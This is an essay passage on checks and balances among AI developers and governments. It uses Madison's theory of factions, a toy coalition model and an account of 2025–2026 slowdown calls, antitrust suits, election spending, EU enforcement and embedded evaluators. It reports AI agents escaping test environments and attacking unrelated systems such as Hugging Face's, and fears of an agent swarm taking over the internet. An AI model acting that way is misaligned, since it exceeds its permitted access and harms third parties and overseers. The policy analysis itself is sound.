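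In *Balance of power* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for spreading power more widely. He is equally wary of powerful governments, companies and mobs. In the past, he argues, large organisations were hard to run, and their ideas and skilled employees spread to competitors. Automation makes large organisations easier to run, and companies can now sell the use of a product without giving up control of it. He therefore wants policies that help technology spread, such as common technical standards and services that connect to a dominant platform without the platform's permission. He also wants better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, so that many people can have powerful tools without endangering one another.

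Of these positions, Buterin's is closest to the extended republic, because it tries to spread AI capabilities among more holders instead of trusting a few to watch each other. Its main difficulty is that some capabilities are too dangerous to spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, though generally in favour of openness, says that a model able to help someone make a pathogen should not be available to unverified strangers. Madison did not face this problem because a faction of a dozen people in 1787 could do little damage to a distant state.

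Littlejohn argues in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* that peace requires one clearly supreme power able to hold the lesser ones in check, not a balance among a few great powers. He cites the Wars of the Roses in fifteenth-century England, where great nobles were strong enough to fight over the crown. Madison agreed in part, writing in No. 51 that a government must first be able to control the governed. But he added that it must then be obliged to control itself, which Littlejohn's principle does not guarantee. A government strong enough to overrule every AI company could also use the companies' systems against its citizens.

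According to Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers takes the middle view that decentralisation works only inside a framework that coordinates the parts, sets their boundaries and steps in when something goes wrong. This view fits the history of the American states, where dispersing power without a national government willing to intervene left slavery and segregation in place.

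### Whether institutions have time to respond

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on the institutions around AI developers than on the number of developers. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. A new drug, for example, still has to pass clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They want to reform such institutions rather than defend them as they are. They call resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

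Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, a developer with a highly capable model would still have to persuade ministries, banks and armies to reorganize their work around it. That would give courts, legislatures and competitors time to respond, and the regular vote by which Madison expected a majority to defeat a minority faction might come soon enough.

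The argument depends on delay affecting everyone equally. A legislature needs hearings and votes before it can act, while an executive that already commands an agency may need only an order. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and states that keep careful human oversight may lose ground to those that don't, which gives everyone a reason to remove the checks that slow them down. Institutional delay protects people best when a would-be oppressor needs the institution's cooperation, as when a judge has to approve a search, and much less when a company or ministry can buy an AI system and start using it.

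### Three developers and a government

A small example combines these arguments. Suppose a government has 8 units of power and three AI developers, A, B and C, have 5, 4 and 3. The units are invented and combine money, computing capacity, legal authority and force. Any alliance with more than 10 of the 20 units can impose its will on the rest. The last column applies the model of juntas, in which members cannot make binding promises.

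| Alliance | Combined power | Can it dominate? | Would it last without law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and A | 13 | Yes | No |
| Government and B | 12 | Yes | No |
| Government and C | 11 | Yes | No |
| Any two developers | 7 to 9 | No | |
| All three developers | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Government, A and B | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Government, A and C | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Government, B and C | 15 | Yes | No |

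No two factions can dominate the others unless one of them is the government. Any of the three developers, even the smallest, would be a sufficient partner, so the government can invite them to compete for the role. Without law, a developer would be foolish to accept, because the government could remove it afterwards. The developers would do better to combine against the government, since each would then have a larger share of the remaining power than in any other lasting alliance. Courts that enforce contracts make a pact with the government safer for a developer, and therefore more tempting. Law protects the public only if it also limits what such a pact can do.

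The balance changes if AI makes the developers' power grow faster than the government's. If each developer's power doubles and the government's stays the same, the government has 8 units and developers A, B and C have 10, 8 and 6. The only pairs that can then dominate are A with the government and A with B, so no pair can dominate without A. If only A grew and the others kept their original power, A could dominate all three without a partner once it had more than 15 units. Having three developers is therefore a safeguard only while their power stays roughly equal.

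Who loses depends on the deal. Suppose the government gives A all its contracts and burdens A's rivals with strict licences, and in return A gives the governing party tools to track its opponents. A gains $15 billion a year, B and C lose $8 billion each, and citizens lose their privacy and $30 billion in higher prices and worse services. B and C have good reason to sue, tell journalists what they know and support the opposition, which benefits the public even though they act out of self-interest.

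If the government instead shares the contracts among all three developers, each gains $4 billion. Citizens lose as much as before, but no developer has a reason to object. Poland's neighbours similarly avoided a quarrel by each taking a share of the country. A settlement that perfectly balances the government and the three developers can therefore be worse for everyone else than a corrupt deal between two of them.

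Requiring more than a bare majority of power could give the others a veto. If an alliance needed 14 units, no pair would be enough, and neither would the three developers together. If it needed 16, A would gain a veto, because the others have only 15 between them. A could then block rules meant to restrain it, which was Madison's complaint about requiring large majorities. A narrower law could avoid this by requiring the consent of a court and of opposition legislators before the government uses AI to watch citizens or run an election, while letting an ordinary majority regulate the developers.

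Dividing the government also helps. If its 8 units consist of 5 for the executive and 3 for the legislature and courts, the executive and A together have 10, which is exactly half and not enough. They succeed if the legislature and courts cooperate, as they may when one party controls all three branches. The government can also buy from at least two developers and keep its records in formats that either can use. B can then readily replace A, and B's engineers know enough to recognise a hidden function in A's system.

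Citizens have no units in the table, but at an election they decide who holds the government's 8. Suppose the exclusive deal costs A $40 billion to set up and brings in $15 billion a year. A would recover its money only in the third year, so it should refuse the deal if a new government is likely to cancel it after two years. The prospect of an honest election therefore discourages the deal. The tracking tools are dangerous because they could make the election less honest, and a court is most likely to prevent that if it reviews the contract before the tools go into use.

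## How AI companies and governments have checked one another so far

The last example used invented amounts of power for three developers and a government. The record of how real AI companies and governments have dealt with one another is short, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. It includes rivalry, in which companies or governments resisted one another, and combination, in which rivals acted together. People who don't build AI have also restrained those who do.

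### Three leaders close together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its general index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, both November 2026). The order changes quickly. On October 28 another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was first, though only selected users had access to it. Neon, released three weeks later, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. As a coding agent it scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

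Competition among AI companies benefits customers, but it does not check political power. American airlines undercut one another's fares and still lobby together through a trade association. AI companies could likewise compete for subscribers while supporting the same bill or all selling a ministry the tools to watch its opponents.

Computing power is concentrated too. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 machines and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. If countries were factions and computing power their only strength, the effective number of factions would be about 1.7. Companies' share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, leaving governments and universities with a small part. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and the country shares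 are based on where the machines are, though another country may control some of them.

Dividing the American share among developers is harder, because they seldom publish totals and rent much of what they use. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also supplies Anthropic with chips and has invested billions of dollars in it. Google has mixed reasons to restrain Anthropic, since it profits when Anthropic does well.

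Some developers publish their models' weights, the files that let anyone with enough hardware run them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. A company that raised its prices or cut off a customer would therefore soon face a substitute. This protection weakens if AI progress speeds up, because a lag of a few months then means a larger gap in ability.

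### The call for a slowdown

The leading companies began to discuss slowing down together in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing rivals, governments and researchers together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. More than 1,300 employees of American companies building the most advanced models then signed an open letter. The letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages in support, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*.

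On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The plan had three steps:

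1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

A competitor publicised OpenAI's failure, as people who favour having several rival AI projects would predict. But Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the worst one had been its own.

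Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that OpenAI's chief executive, the head of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call that day. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These rivals reached agreement through public posts, whereas the sellers in the Exeter experiment needed a minute of typed chat to raise their prices. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was not unanimous.

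On November 30 the companies again made statements within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) add that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and that the government could block training or releases.

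Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. These proposals overlap but are not one plan. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic.

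The companies have cooperated much more in what they say than in what they do. Hassabis backed the September call, but Google then released a new model about every two weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic unilaterally delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company slowing alone apparently changes little, which is the usual argument for an agreement.

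### A safety agreement or a cartel

When companies agree to hold back, each is tempted to break the agreement, as sellers are when they fix prices. Unlike price-fixing, which raises what the public pays, a safety agreement benefits the public.

Four subscribers took the second view to court on September 18. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that they object to a private agreement that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the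 government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

American law draws a similar line between joint lobbying and private agreements. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that hurt truckers, because antitrust law does not forbid rivals to petition the government jointly. In 1978 it rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to unsafe buildings. So the companies may lobby together for a speed limit, but if they secretly agreed on one themselves, making AI safer would probably not excuse them. The plaintiffs must also prove an agreement, and three executives who publicly agreed with a rival's essay may simply have shared its author's opinion.

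Amodei's September essay said that some coordination would need government support and suggested a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin. The request seems to have grown. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, a broad exemption is harder to justify.

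Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, had already said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His warning was an outside restraint on companies acting together, which would be valuable if they were forming a cartel but harmful if a joint slowdown were the only way to avoid a disaster.

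David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the related charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If complying cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it, while one with $100 million would spend half. The charge is strong if the law covers everybody but much weaker if it covers only the most advanced models, though VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

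Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially if led by the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to all would keep the leader in front.

But the waiting period could also hurt the leader. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, a competitor six months behind could catch up by as much as two or three months with each generation. A leader seeking only to protect its position would be unwise to propose that version, and it would not ordinarily ask for a government that could stop its own training.

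The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that many regulations have two kinds of supporter, those who believe in the rule and those who profit from it, as when Baptists and bootleggers both wanted bars closed on Sundays. An executive can be both at once. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. So the fear looks real, but a sincere fear can still produce a rule that shuts out competitors. Who writes the rule and who can change it matter more, and on that the November proposals are better than a private pact because they ask Congress to decide. Whatever the motive, no agreement has worked so far, since the leading companies have kept releasing models at a rapid pace.

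### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

The companies and their backers took opposite sides in the congressional elections of November 2026. Much of their money went through super PACs, American committees that may raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national policy favouring rapid development, and opposed separate state laws and candidates who supported stricter rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit with allied super PACs, wanted companies to disclose more about their models and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

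The donors who gave the larger sum did not get the results they wanted. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Public First had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and the vote supports a weaker one. It was a bad year for Republicans in general. Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million trying to keep Congress Republican and also failed, according to *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026), an opinion piece in The Fulcrum. That was nearly four times Leading the Future's opening commitments and Anthropic's gift combined. Many of the candidates might have lost whatever their views on AI. Leading the Future also backs candidates from both parties,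 so Republican losses are only part of its record. A committee that spends most on close races should expect to lose many of them.

This rivalry had a political purpose, so it comes closer to Madison's checks than price competition does. Candidates who angered one set of donors could hope for help from another. But both Brockman's money and Anthropic's came from the AI business, so a candidate who took up a grievance that neither shared, such as a town losing its call centre to software, would have attracted no such help. The sides were also less fixed than their spending suggests, since Brockman signed the OpenAI memo asking for shared limits less than four weeks after the election.

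Voters were the stronger check, as Madison expected. The committees spent heavily to prevent the result and failed. But one election is weak evidence about the next, particularly if the committees learn to spend earlier, in primaries where few people vote.

### Restraint from Washington and Brussels

The American government has mostly declined to restrain the companies. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. VandeHei and Allen wrote that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

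The administration did restore a form of government review in June 2026, when Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days to examine powerful models before their public release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes how a May draft had allowed 90 days, and how Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from Sacks, a venture capitalist. People with a stake in the rule had weakened it before it took effect, much as Lowi found with farm policy.

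On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord asks for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei called it only a start. Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. He told an interviewer in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

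The companies police themselves under the accord, so it is closer to a government-approved combination of companies than to the outside restraint it resembles. Nearly all the leading American developers signed it, so few competitors outside it have a reason to complain if the signers stop keeping their promises.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. The presence of other developers did not protect Anthropic, because the government could turn to another supplier, and the court helped it more than its competitors did.

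That dispute bears on the proposed power to block training. An official who can stop an unsafe model can also stop a company that has offended the president, and outsiders may find the technical grounds hard to judge. Madison's answer to such problems was to divide the power. In this case, for example, an agency could order a halt and a court would have to confirm it within days. Congress has not passed any version of the proposal, so nobody knows which form it would take.

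The European Union has more power and has begun to use it. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). The maximum fine is €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, and €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The rule therefore has the same bias against small companies that Sacks complained of.

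The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. This is the clearest form of outside restraint, since the Commission does not build models and can impose penalties. Europe also gets little of the leading companies' profits, so it has less reason to be lenient with them, just as Britain had little to gain from dividing Belgium. But European businesses depend on American models, so banning one would hurt them.

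### Local voters and resident evaluators

The most consistent resistance has come from American towns and counties. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

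Olson's theory helps explain why these voters acted when larger publics often do not. A data center's effects on electricity bills, water and air fall heavily on a few thousand neighbours, who have a lot to lose and can meet in one room. Their votes are a direct outside check on where companies build, but they hardly affect what companies do with the models. A company that loses in one county can also try the next. Distance makes it harder for those counties to act together, as Brutus warned.

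Outside evaluators can see much more. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own staff. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), compares them to examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

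Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators work under voluntary agreements with the companies. They can warn the public but cannot order anyone to stop training. METR's presence at both companies lets it compare them, but its blind spots could affect the oversight of two of the three leaders. How independent the evaluators are will become clear only when they want to publish something that a company badly wants to keep quiet. By early December, METR had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months.
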